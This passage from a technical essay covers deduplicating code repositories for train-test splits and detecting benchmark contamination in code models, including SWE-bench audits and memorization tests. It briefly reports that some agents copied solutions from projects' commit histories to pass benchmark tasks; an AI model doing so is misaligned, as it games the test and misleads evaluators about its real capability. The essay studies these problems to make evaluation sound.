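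Spinellis, Kotti and Mockus (2020), in *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication*, cut the false links more directly. Their largest group initially had 4.3 million members, including the Linux kernel and Microsoft's code editor. Requiring two shared commits instead of one only reduced it to 3.2 million. Many of the false links came from personal websites whose owners had built and stored a site from one template, then done the same with another template in the same repository. Spinellis and colleagues removed these sites and many weakly connected repositories. They also traced the shortest path between pairs of famous but unrelated projects and removed the obscure repositories in between.

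The resulting map links 10.6 million copies to about 2.5 million parent projects. It identifies 30,095 duplicates, including 2,614 copies of Linux, in Reaper, a collection of 1.85 million projects whose makers had already excluded forks. The map made by community detection identifies 80,079 duplicates in the same collection. Copies therefore make up between 1.6% and 4.3% of Reaper, depending on what counts as related.

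For a train-test split, missing a link between related repositories does more harm than adding a false one, because a missed link lets test code into the training set, while a false link only forces two unrelated projects onto the same side. It therefore makes sense to err toward linking repositories, but not so far that it creates a group like the one with 13.9 million members, which held 12% of all repositories. A researcher who put that group in the training set would have few well-known projects left to test on.

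Shared commits cannot reveal a copy whose owner discarded the commit history. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) therefore also counts two repositories as related if the same complete source tree, from the top directory down, appears in both histories. An identical subdirectory is not enough, because then any two projects with a copy of the same library would count as forks.

### Splitting six repositories

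Suppose the accounting company has published its software, and a researcher collects these six repositories:

| Repository | What it is | Link to another repository |
|---|---|---|
| `ledger-core` | The company's original | None needed |
| `ana/ledger-core` | A fork with one small correction | GitHub records the fork |
| `openbooks` | A successor that a new team runs under a new name | Shares commits with `ledger-core` |
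| `bookkeeper` | A downloaded release of `openbooks`, stored with a new history | Once had the same top directory as `openbooks` |
| `flower-shop` | An online shop, with a copy of the jQuery library | None |
| `tide-table` | A website for sailors, with a copy of the jQuery library | None |

If the researcher treats these as six separate projects and picks two at random for testing, there are 15 possible pairs. Only one pair, `flower-shop` and `tide-table`, contains no ledger code. In the other 14, at least one test repository is a version of the ledger software, and two or three other versions are in the training set.

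The procedure that avoids this has five steps.

1. Link two repositories if GitHub records one as a fork of the other, if they share a commit, or if their top directories were once identical.
2. Follow the links to form groups. `bookkeeper` has no direct link to `ledger-core`, but both have one to `openbooks`.
3. Inspect the largest groups, and cut any repository that joins unrelated projects.
4. Assign each group whole, at random, to training, validation or testing.
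5. Compare individual files across the sets and remove the copies that remain.

The first two steps produce three groups: the four ledger repositories, `flower-shop`, and `tide-table`. If the draw sends `tide-table` to the test set and the rest to training, no training repository is related to the test repository, but both sets still contain the jQuery file. Grouping `flower-shop` with `tide-table` because they share this file would be a mistake, since the same rule would put a large part of the web into one group. The fifth step instead removes jQuery from the test set, which is also more realistic because the programmers of `tide-table` never type jQuery's code themselves.

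If the draw had put the ledger group in the test set, the researcher would have needed to keep only one of its four repositories there. Otherwise the ledger code would have counted about four times in the average score.

### How duplicates change a score

In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) distinguishes duplicates by where the copies fall. Duplicates within the training set make a model give extra weight to copied code. Duplicates within the test set give copied code extra weight in the score. Cross-set duplicates, which have one copy in the training set and another in the test set, let the model score well by memorizing.

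To find near-duplicates, Allamanis compared only the identifiers and literals (fixed values such as numbers and quoted text) in each file. He measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two files share divided by the total number of items in either file. Two files count as near-duplicates if the index is above 0.8 when each identifier or literal is counted once, and above 0.7 when repeats are included.

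Two versions of a file might each have 45 distinct names and values, with 41 in common. The first index is then 41/(45 + 45 − 41), or 0.84. If the names and values occur 120 times in one version and 130 times in the other, with 105 occurrences in common, the second index is 105/(120 + 130 − 105), or 0.72. With these scores, the files count as near-duplicates. The second test rules out pairs that use the same names and values in very different amounts.

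Allamanis excluded files with fewer than 20 identifiers and treated similarity as transitive, so a chain of similar files formed one cluster. This could group files that are not alike, but all 200 random pairs that Allamanis inspected by hand were duplicates. The check shows that the method produces few false positives, but it doesn't measure how many duplicates the method misses.

In ten collections that researchers had used to train code models, between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files were surplus copies, even though the collections' creators had already removed exact duplicates. Concode, a set of Java methods, had the highest share. Single methods are short and often routine, so they match more easily than whole files.

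Allamanis then derived how surplus copies affect an average. Let D be all the files in a set and X the distinct ones. The duplication factor is the surplus share,

$$d = \frac{|D| - |X|}{|D|},$$

and the measured score is

$$\hat{f} = (1-d)\,\bar{f} + d\,\beta,$$

where f̄ is the average when each distinct file counts once, and β is the average over the surplus copies.

Suppose a test set has 100 files, of which 75 are distinct and 25 are surplus copies, so d is 0.25. The model scores 0.40 on average over the distinct files and 0.80 over the copies. Then

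$$\hat{f} = 0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.$$

The researcher reports 0.50 for a model that scores 0.40 when each file counts once. If the model had also scored 0.40 on the copies, the average would have stayed at 0.40, so repetition changes the score only if the repeated files are easier or harder than the rest.

Duplicated files are usually easier for the model when the training set contains them too. The formula doesn't correct for this, because a file that occurs once in each set doesn't count as a surplus copy, even though the model can still reproduce it from the training data. The 0.40 is a fair estimate for new code only after the researcher has also removed duplicates shared between the two sets.

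### What removing the duplicates did

To measure the effect of cross-set duplicates, Allamanis trained each model on data with duplicates, then tested it twice, once with the cross-set duplicates in the test set and once without them. The last column of the table shows results for a separate model trained and tested without duplicates.

| Task and model | Measure | Duplicates in training and across sets | Duplicates in training only | No duplicates |
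|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, small neural model | All tokens correct | 55.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Completion, small neural model | Identifiers correct | 17.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Completion, PHOG | Identifiers correct | 61.4% | 48.9% | 49.1% |
| Completion, PHOG | Quoted text correct | 43.9% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Naming variables, JsNice | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | 29.4% |
| Naming methods, code2vec | F1 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 46.0 |
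| Describing functions, Seq2Seq | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 | not measured |

The first five rows use JavaScript-150k, a collection in which about a fifth of the files are extra copies. Duplicates raised the small model's accuracy on identifiers from 8.6% to 17.7%, but added only 6 points across all tokens. The gap in Py150-Wilds was also larger for names, which are hard to predict unless the model has memorized them from a copy of the file. If a quarter of the test identifiers came from duplicated files, the model must have predicted about 45% of those correctly to reach 17.7% overall, about five times its accuracy on the rest.

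Larger models gained more from duplicates. When Allamanis increased the size of the small neural model by using more numbers to represent each token, the gap between the two test scores grew. A comparison on duplicated data can therefore favor a larger model just because it memorizes more. Allamanis suggests also testing a model that only looks up the most similar training examples. If this lookup model does surprisingly well, the data probably contain duplicates.

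It is much less clear whether duplicates also make the trained model worse. Allamanis concludes that training on them almost always lowers performance on new code, but most of the differences between the last two columns are about a point or less, and some models did better when trained with duplicates. JsNice did 5 points better with them, perhaps because removing them left it with less data. This experiment gives strong evidence for removing duplicates from the test set but only weak evidence for removing them from training.

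All of these splits divided files at random. Splitting by project reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Java-Large, a collection of 1.9 million files, a random split would leave 24.1% of the test files with a duplicate in the training set, compared with 8.9% for the project split supplied with the collection. If the model scored 0.80 on those 8.9% and 0.40 on the rest, its average would be 0.44, still 4 points too high. So the file comparison in the fifth step is necessary even after grouping repositories carefully.

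Removing copies is not enough on its own either, as the filtered mixed-project scores of Nie and colleagues showed. In *Idioms*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025) trained models to reconstruct C source code from compiled programs, and they both removed copies and split the data by project. Without that split, a model could learn a project's own data types from some functions and reuse them on others, even with no duplicates. Dramko and colleagues cite an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which failing to split by project inflated results on a similar task, predicting variable names, by 200% to 300%.

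### When duplicates belong in the test

Allamanis argues that whether to keep duplicated code in a test set depends on the code the tool will be used on. Developers paste long copied blocks instead of typing them, so a completion tool rarely has to predict such blocks, and its test set should exclude them.

JsNice, which restores readable names to shortened or scrambled variables in JavaScript code, is a different case. Its developers told Allamanis that users often submit files that include well-known libraries, in many different versions. The tool therefore needs to recognize a library from a previous version, so both the training and the test data should include such copies. For those users, 55.0% may be a better forecast than 34.4%, depending on what share of the code they submit comes from libraries.

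Near-duplicates can also be useful in training, since small variations may teach a model which details matter. Instead of deleting them, a researcher can give them less weight. If a file belongs to a cluster of c copies, each copy counts 1/c:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left( \frac{1}{c_k} \sum_{j=1}^{c_k} s_{kj} \right).$$

Here N is the number of clusters, and s with the indices k and j is the score of copy j in cluster k. A file without copies is a cluster of one.

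The four ledger repositories each contain a version of `open_ledger`, so each version would get a weight of one quarter, and together they would have the same influence as one ordinary function. This weighting works for the training loss and for repeats within the test set. It doesn't fix duplicates shared between the training and test sets, because a model can memorize a training example even at a low weight, so each cluster still has to stay on one side of the split.

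### How MinHash finds near-duplicates in large collections

Allamanis compared every file with every other. For the 112,000 files of JavaScript-150k, this meant about 6 billion comparisons and took five hours on a 16-core machine. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, and collections for training large models have billions of files. Their makers mostly use MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard index from a short summary of each file.

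*UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a recent version, which works as follows.

1. The program converts a file to lower case, evens out the spacing, and cuts the text into shingles, overlapping runs of five tokens. A file of 104 tokens has 100 shingles.
2. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. The program keeps only the smallest number in the file.
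3. It repeats this with 255 different hash functions, so that 255 numbers now stand for the file.
4. It divides the 255 numbers into 17 bands of 15. Two files become candidates if all 15 numbers match in at least one band, which the program can find by sorting, without comparing every pair.
5. It links files that share enough bands (one, two or three, depending on the type of file) and treats each connected group as a cluster of near-duplicates.

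The second step works because every distinct shingle in the two files is equally likely to have the smallest number. The files have the same minimum only if that shingle occurs in both. The chance of this is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles across both files, which is the Jaccard index J. The share of matching minimums therefore estimates J.

The bands turn this estimate into a fairly sharp cutoff. One band matches with probability J¹⁵, so at least one of the 17 matches with probability

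$$1 - (1 - J^{15})^{17}.$$

The chance that two files become a candidate pair is 98% if their index is 0.9, 46% at 0.8, 8% at 0.7 and about 0.05% at 0.5. Using more bands with fewer numbers in each catches less similar copies, but also produces more false candidates.

Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, reports that The Stack, a large public collection of code, first used single-token shingles and a threshold of 0.85. The SantaCoder team changed to five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16% to 20% of the files. StarCoder and the second version of The Stack kept those settings.

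Dramko and colleagues used MinHash to compare whole repositories. They treated all the C files in a repository as one long document, clustered the documents, and kept one repository from each cluster. This finds old versions and lightly modified copies of a project even if they share no history, but it won't find a small library inside a large project. If a project with 20,000 shingles contains a library with 1,000, their Jaccard index is only 0.05. The low score is useful for forming groups, since projects shouldn't be grouped together just because they contain the same library, but the copied functions can still end up on both sides of the split.

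### What deduplication leaves in the data

A collection described as deduplicated may still contain many copies. *UltraData-Code* keeps half of the files in each cluster of duplicates, rounded up. The whole process, including the removal of about 472 million data files, cut the collection by 44% and left 3.98 billion files. Some repetition of popular code may be useful in a training set, but anyone who draws a test set from the collection has to remove the remaining copies.

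A program that keeps one file per cluster protects a test set only if it runs on the training and test data together. If it runs on the training data alone, it keeps one copy of a test file that appears there. Chopra makes this point about bug fixes. In the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench, a fix survives in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed, so a program that keeps one version from each cluster may well keep one with the fix.

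Some newer training sets include every version of every file. Chopra also measured how much this adds, using a random sample of 306 repositories. The full history of a typical repository was 19 times the size of its current code. Removing exact duplicates had almost no effect, because every version differs a little from the last. Removing near-duplicates using MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 reduced the history to about twice the size of the current code.

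The program Chopra tested keeps whichever version comes first in its input, regardless of date. In the sample, it kept the current version of only 52% of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised this to 94% and added very little data. Chopra trained no models, so the measurements don't show whether newer versions make a better training set.

In a time-segmented split, if the researcher deduplicates the training and test files together and keeps only the newest version of each, older versions disappear from the training set. A company training a model on its own past code would have those versions. It is better to deduplicate the training period separately and then score the model only on the lines that changed later. In the typical repository Chopra studied, only 8.7% of the text in a changed file was new, so a score over the whole file would mostly measure copying.

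MinHash on files also misses smaller copied passages. After deduplicating a snapshot of the same 306 repositories, Chopra found that in the median repository, 4.5% of the source code was still in passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in the repository's other files. If the test examples are functions, the researcher needs to compare functions. *Code2Doc* (2025), a collection of functions with their documentation, does this by stripping out comments and spacing, deleting exact matches, and then running MinHash on the names in each remaining function.

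### Renamed, rewritten and translated copies

Renaming a single variable can hide a copy from MinHash. Suppose the variable occurs four times, well apart, in the file with 104 tokens. Each renamed occurrence changes five shingles, so 20 of the 100 are new. The two versions share 80 of 120 distinct shingles, so their Jaccard index is 0.67, just below a threshold of 0.7. Allamanis's method would catch this copy because only one name differs. But it relies on names and literals, so it would miss a copy in which someone had renamed everything.

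*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) finds duplicates despite renaming in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. It removes the variable names and constants from each proof and compares the structure that remains. The same method could work for ordinary code, but it would need a minimum length because many short functions have the same structure without having been copied.

A rewritten copy may share neither names nor structure with the original. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports that MinHash misses paraphrases among written claims, so it adds a comparison of meaning, in which a language model turns each claim into a vector and a program measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found reworded versions of programming puzzles from two test sets in training data. It also surveyed how the makers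 of leading models say they keep test material out of training. The specific methods they name all compare wording. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions comparing meaning, and it doesn't explain how this is done.

Translation into another programming language hides a copy even more completely. *UltraData-Code* compares only files with the same extension, so it never compares a Python file with its Java translation. *CIDR* (2026), a collection of industrial code, partly guards against this by searching for known PHP, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust translations of two sets of Python puzzles. It removed any file that shared 13 tokens in a row with a puzzle solution, which came to 907 of 404,720 files. However, 380 of those matched a single PHP solution that uses a common way of dividing a list. Most of the matches were probably ordinary code rather than copies, and the search can only find translations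 that somebody has already collected.

The evidence on rewritten and translated code comes from programming puzzles, which are short and have thousands of published solutions. A company's billing module is much less likely to exist in a second programming language, so rewritten and translated copies probably matter less for tests on whole projects, except where a well-known library has versions in several languages.

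A researcher who is worried about them can use a slower comparison for the test set, because it is usually small. Dramko and colleagues had 2,322 test functions and 154,301 training functions. Checking each test function against every training function takes about 360 million comparisons, far fewer than the 6 billion that Allamanis ran on one machine.

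## Checking whether a pretrained model has already seen the test projects

A researcher can split and clean the fine-tuning data perfectly and still test on code the model has already trained on, because fine-tuning starts from a base model whose pretraining data somebody else chose. If the accounting company published `ledger-core` in 2023, a base model from 2025 has probably trained on it, even if the researcher leaves the project out of the fine-tuning set in 2026.

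Developers can check whether their own training tasks overlap with the test projects. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company made sure the training tasks for its coding model shared no repositories with SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks for testing agents. The base model could still have encountered those repositories in pretraining.

If the base model saw the test projects in pretraining, the measured transfer gain can be too small or too large. A model that already completes most of `ledger-core` from memory can improve only slightly after training on two hundred other projects, so the gain looks too small. But the added data may also teach the model the format of the task, such as how to write a one-sentence summary. The gain then looks too large, because the model can use that format to present what it already remembered about `ledger-core`.

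### Seeing the code and seeing the answer

A model may have seen a project's code without having seen a test task or its solution. Suppose a customer reports in March 2025 that `ledger-core` ignores time zones, and a programmer fixes the bug in April. A model trained on a January copy of the code has seen the project's files and function names but can't have seen the fix. A model trained on a June copy has seen the corrected function, even if its data left out the bug report. If a researcher later turns this bug into a test task, the first model has the advantage of having trained on the project, and the second may also be able to reproduce the fix from its training data.

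OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because models had been exposed to answers and because some tests were faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

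The two problems reinforce each other, because when a test requires a name that the task description doesn't state, a model that remembers the name is more likely to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the statement that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

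OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identifier to give the corrected code and its line numbers. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected, so the audit proves that the models had seen some tasks but doesn't show how much this raises their scores.

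### Searching an open training corpus

The most direct check is to search the pretraining data for the test projects and tasks. This is possible only if the model's developers have published that data, which rules out the leading commercial models.

With open data, researchers can also measure how exposure affects a score. In *On Inter-Dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), López and colleagues searched for examples that CodeSearchNet shared with five fine-tuning datasets. They pretrained one version of a model with the shared examples and another without them, fine-tuned both, and compared their scores on those examples. They concluded that the overlap can threaten the validity of test results, and that the fine-tuning method affects how much. The comparison is unusually clean because the two versions differ only in exposure, but repeating it with a current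 model would require pretraining that model twice.

LessLeak-Bench, a 2025 survey of 83 software benchmarks, compared them with the training data of StarCoder, an open code model from 2023. The average overlap was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. Overlap was 100% for QuixBugs, a small set of faulty programs. These averages are out of date because newer models have had years more public code to train on, including copies and discussions of the benchmarks.

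The Heap (2025) collects code in 57 languages under licenses that many developers of open models avoid, and removes anything that duplicates other public training collections. It is suitable for testing a model trained only on those collections, but a model whose training data is secret may still have seen the code.

A search of an open corpus can also miss exposure. Most text comparisons fail to detect renamed and reworded copies, and the answer to a task may appear in release notes or a forum post rather than in code. A researcher therefore has to search for the project's files, its issues and the text of each fix. Finding the files shows only that the model was exposed to the project, but finding a fix casts doubt on whether that task is a valid test.

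### Tasks dated after the training cutoff

If a model's training data are secret, a researcher can test it on tasks created after those data end. A model whose training really ended before a GitHub issue appeared can't have memorized that issue's fix. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) name two benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, that continually add recent issues for this reason.

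A model may, however, have seen code newer than its published cutoff, because companies keep training their models after pretraining, often on tasks from public repositories. *SWE-rebench V2* provides 32,079 such training tasks from 3,617 repositories, dated 2014 to 2025. Each new model must also be tested on newer tasks, so the tasks for two models tested a few months apart may differ in difficulty.

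More importantly, a date check doesn't remove exposure to the project. Django has been public for two decades, and a model trained on its code has learned where the login functions are, what the helpers do and how its developers name things. A bug reported in Django yesterday tests the model on a later point in a project it has already seen, much as a time-segmented split does, rather than testing transfer to a project it has never seen, such as the accounting company's private software.

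Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, measured how much models know about such projects. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and an issue's text, and asked which file needed to change. The models saw no code or file list. About a quarter of the issues in SWE-bench Verified reveal the file's path, so the researchers also scored the rest separately. The table shows averages over the ten models.

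| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues without a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 217 | 50% | 39% |
| Seven popular Python repositories outside SWE-bench | 245 | 50% | 37% |
| Eleven C# repositories | 75 | 25% | 12% |

Accuracy was 17 points lower on newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified, although the repositories were the same. This suggests that the models had seen the tasks themselves, unless the newer bugs were harder to locate. The real effect could be larger, because most of the newer issues date from after SWE-bench's cutoff but before the training cutoffs of the models, which came out in 2024 and 2025.

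Liang and colleagues also conclude that the models are biased toward SWE-bench's repositories, based on their lower accuracy in the seven outside projects, which include NumPy and PyTorch. But that comparison is between old, much-discussed tasks and other tasks. In a fairer comparison, using newer issues, the models did equally well inside and outside SWE-bench's repositories. The text of *The SWE-Bench Illusion* gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues, which would support a bias, but the bars in its chart run from 43% to 59%.

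The seven outside projects are famous too, so equal accuracy doesn't show that knowing a project is no help. In both groups, the models named the right file for nearly 40% of the issues that gave no path, without seeing any part of the repository. In the C# repositories, which have about as many files, they did so for only 12%. Folder conventions in C# may explain some of the difference, and a good programmer could guess some paths in any project. Still, a project that a model knows this well isn't new to it, even if the bug is recent.

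### Private projects and SWE-bench Pro

A project that has never been public avoids exposure to both its code and its tasks. SWE-bench Pro includes such projects. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks in three sets, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* gives the number of repositories in each:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 public repositories.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other public repositories. Scale keeps these tasks to itself for later analysis.
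- The private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that belong to startups.

The repositories in the first two sets have copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale Labs expects this to discourage companies from training on this code. But a license doesn't stop anyone from downloading the code, so only the private set offers strong protection.

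Scores are lower on the private set. The 2025 results in the table come from Scale Labs. The 2026 private scores come from Morph, which sells AI coding tools and copied Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Year of comparison | Public set | Private set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
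| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

Morph's table also compares GPT-5's private score of 14.9% with a public score of 41.8%, which probably exaggerates the drop because the two runs had different limits. Scale Labs ran some models with a cost cap and at most 50 turns, and others with no cost cap and 250 turns. The 2025 comparison, with 23.1% on the public set, is fairer for GPT-5.

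These differences could come from exposure to the public repositories, but the private projects might also be harder. In the 2025 results, every model resolved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some public repositories, while some models resolved more than 50% in others. Given that variation, choosing a different 18 codebases could easily move the average by 10 points. The small number of private tasks adds a margin of error of up to 6 points.

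Memorized fixes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro in early 2026 and found far fewer signs of exposure than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. General knowledge of the public projects is harder to rule out as a cause. Scores have also improved on private code. The best private score in the table rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in about a year, though some of that increase may come from the looser limits on newer runs.

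Faulty tasks complicate the comparison further. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The audit covered the 731 public tasks, so the share in the private set may differ. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% and notes that some tests require the exact class names from the original fix, which rewards memory, as with `edit_only`.

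The best public score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Some high scores have a cause other than pretraining. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An agent can do this in a project it has never seen, so testers also have to remove later commits from the agent's copy of the repository.

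The held-out set could help separate these explanations because, like the public set, it uses public code, but its tasks are unpublished. If a model did equally well on the public and held-out sets but worse on the private one, exposure to the published tasks would be an unlikely cause of the gap. The remaining explanations would be that the model was familiar with the public code or that the private projects were harder. To separate those two, Scale would need private and public projects of similar size, language and difficulty, or a model that had trained on neither.

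Researchers can also test on newly written projects. They know when these were written and can make them as hard as necessary, but a project written in a few weeks rarely has the tangled history of one that a company has maintained for ten years. New and private projects also use libraries the model has already seen, which is not a flaw in a test of transfer because programmers' own new projects use such libraries too.

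### Asking about a repository without giving access

A researcher can also ask a model about a project without showing it the code, as Liang and colleagues did with file paths. A correct, detailed answer that the question doesn't give away suggests that the model has seen the project. This method works even when the training data are secret.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 10 of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench. An AI agent explored each repository, wrote a detailed answer about how some part of the code works, and then wrote a question to fit the answer. This produced 528 questions that can be answered from the code alone. Four models answered them under three conditions: with no repository, with the repository stripped of comments and documentation, and with the full repository. Another model graded each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity,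 combined into a single score from 0 to 1.

| Model | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Although the questions were new, they were about old, well-known projects, and the models scored 0.5 on average without opening a file. They averaged 0.629 on 100 further questions that depend on the documentation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models recall a library's purpose and usage more easily than details of its code.

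A score of 0.5 combines memory with educated guessing in unknown proportions, so it doesn't mean that the models had memorized half the answers. The question itself contains clues, and a plausible general answer earns some points. To measure how many points guessing earns, the researchers would have needed questions about a project that no model could have seen.

Access to the code raised the average score by 0.36 on the 528 questions. The abstract of *Code-QA-Bench* gives a smaller gain of 0.23, which comes from the 100 documentation questions. Claude scored much higher than DeepSeek without the code but almost the same with it, so Claude's greater prior knowledge did not help it much once both models had the code. Claude also wrote the reference answers, which may have raised its scores. Prior exposure can still affect the code-only score, because the stripped repositories kept all their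 names and a model that recognizes Django's classes can use what it already knows about them.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remembered individual tasks. Human experts divided each issue in SWE-bench Verified into small pieces and revealed them to a model one round at a time, from general to specific. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced details it had not yet received. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

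Liang and colleagues looked for exact copying instead. They gave models the lines that precede each changed passage in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These figures also lack a baseline, because the researchers didn't run this test on newer issues or outside projects. Some exact matches may not come from memory, since a changed passage can be a single line that any competent model would write.

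Their other copying test did include such comparisons. They deleted the functions that the fix had changed, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and measured the share of five-token runs in its answer that also appeared in the real functions. For Claude 4 Opus, this share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the outside projects. Ordinary skill probably accounts for most of the two lower figures, so the gap of about 17 points between the first two figures is better evidence of memorized fixes than the 31.6%.

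None of these tests can prove that a model hasn't seen a project. A model may fail to recall a fix when asked, yet recognize the right solution when it sees the surrounding code. Its developers may also have trained it not to repeat long passages of its training data. The tests can also make a model appear to have seen a project when it hasn't, if the person or model asking the questions gives away the answer. OpenAI's questioner had access to the real fix, so OpenAI had to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

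### Disguising a familiar repository

Chen and colleagues went further and measured how much agents lose when a familiar repository becomes hard to recognize. They changed each task in SWE-bench Verified in four ways, without changing what the software does or fixing the bug:

1. A language model reworded the issue.
2. A program consistently replaced the project's own names for files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. Names from outside libraries stayed the same.
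3. A program shuffled the order of functions and classes in the files that the real fix changes.
4. An AI agent rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

The agent worked only with the new names. The software translated its commands and final changes back to the original names, so the researchers could use the benchmark's normal tests. They ran each task with three different sets of new names and averaged the results.

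| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes | Agent actions per task, original and all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not measured | 42.3% | 51 and 92 |

The full disguise lowered resolve rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini's rate fell the most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure. Rewording the issue made almost no difference, while changing the names caused most of the drop for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. In the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues analyzed, more than 80% of the additional actions were for exploring the repository. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

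On the disguised bugs, the agents kept between about 75% (Gemini) and 92% (DeepSeek) of their original success rate. This is evidence against the idea that they solve SWE-bench Verified mainly by recall. However, an agent may still recognize a disguised bug from its structure, so the drop in success doesn't capture the full effect of prior exposure.

The disguise could also overstate the effect, because it removes useful information along with familiar names. Any programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the class involves database queries, while `LedgerSuite` would mislead even someone who had never heard of Django. To check whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, although it took 8% more actions with it.

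That result supports their interpretation, but it rests on only 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The researchers also ran this check on just one model.

If the result holds up in a larger test, it would suggest that knowledge of particular tasks matters more on SWE-bench Verified than general knowledge of the projects. Some of the 110 new tasks came from old, widely used repositories, and there the disguise made the agent do more work without lowering the overall resolve rate. Liang and colleagues found equal accuracy on newer issues inside and outside SWE-bench's repositories, which is consistent with this. But neither experiment includes projects known to be absent from pretraining, so neither can show how much worse an agent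 would do on the accounting company's private code.

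## Comparing training sets and counting projects, not only examples

To find out whether other projects' data contributed to a score, a researcher has to train several versions of the same model on different data and test them all on the same examples.

### Five versions of one model

Suppose the accounting company wants a model that writes comments for its functions. It has 400 functions with comments, and a public collection has 200,000 more from other projects. The experiment needs five versions, or arms. The invented scores below show the share of the model's comments on the company's later functions that its programmers accept.

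| Arm | What the model gets | Accepted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No fine-tuning | 40% |
| Cross-project data only | 200,000 functions from other projects | 46% |
| Project-specific data only | The company's 400 functions | 49% |
| Both | All 200,400 functions | 51% |
| Base model with context | No fine-tuning, but relevant project files in each request | 47% |

In the table, adding other projects' data raises the score by 6 percentage points if the company has no examples of its own (40% to 46%), but by only 2 if it does (49% to 51%). The gain shrinks because the model already learns some of the same things from the company's own functions, such as how long a comment should be. The 6-point gain is the better planning estimate for a start-up, and the 2-point gain is better for a company with a long history.

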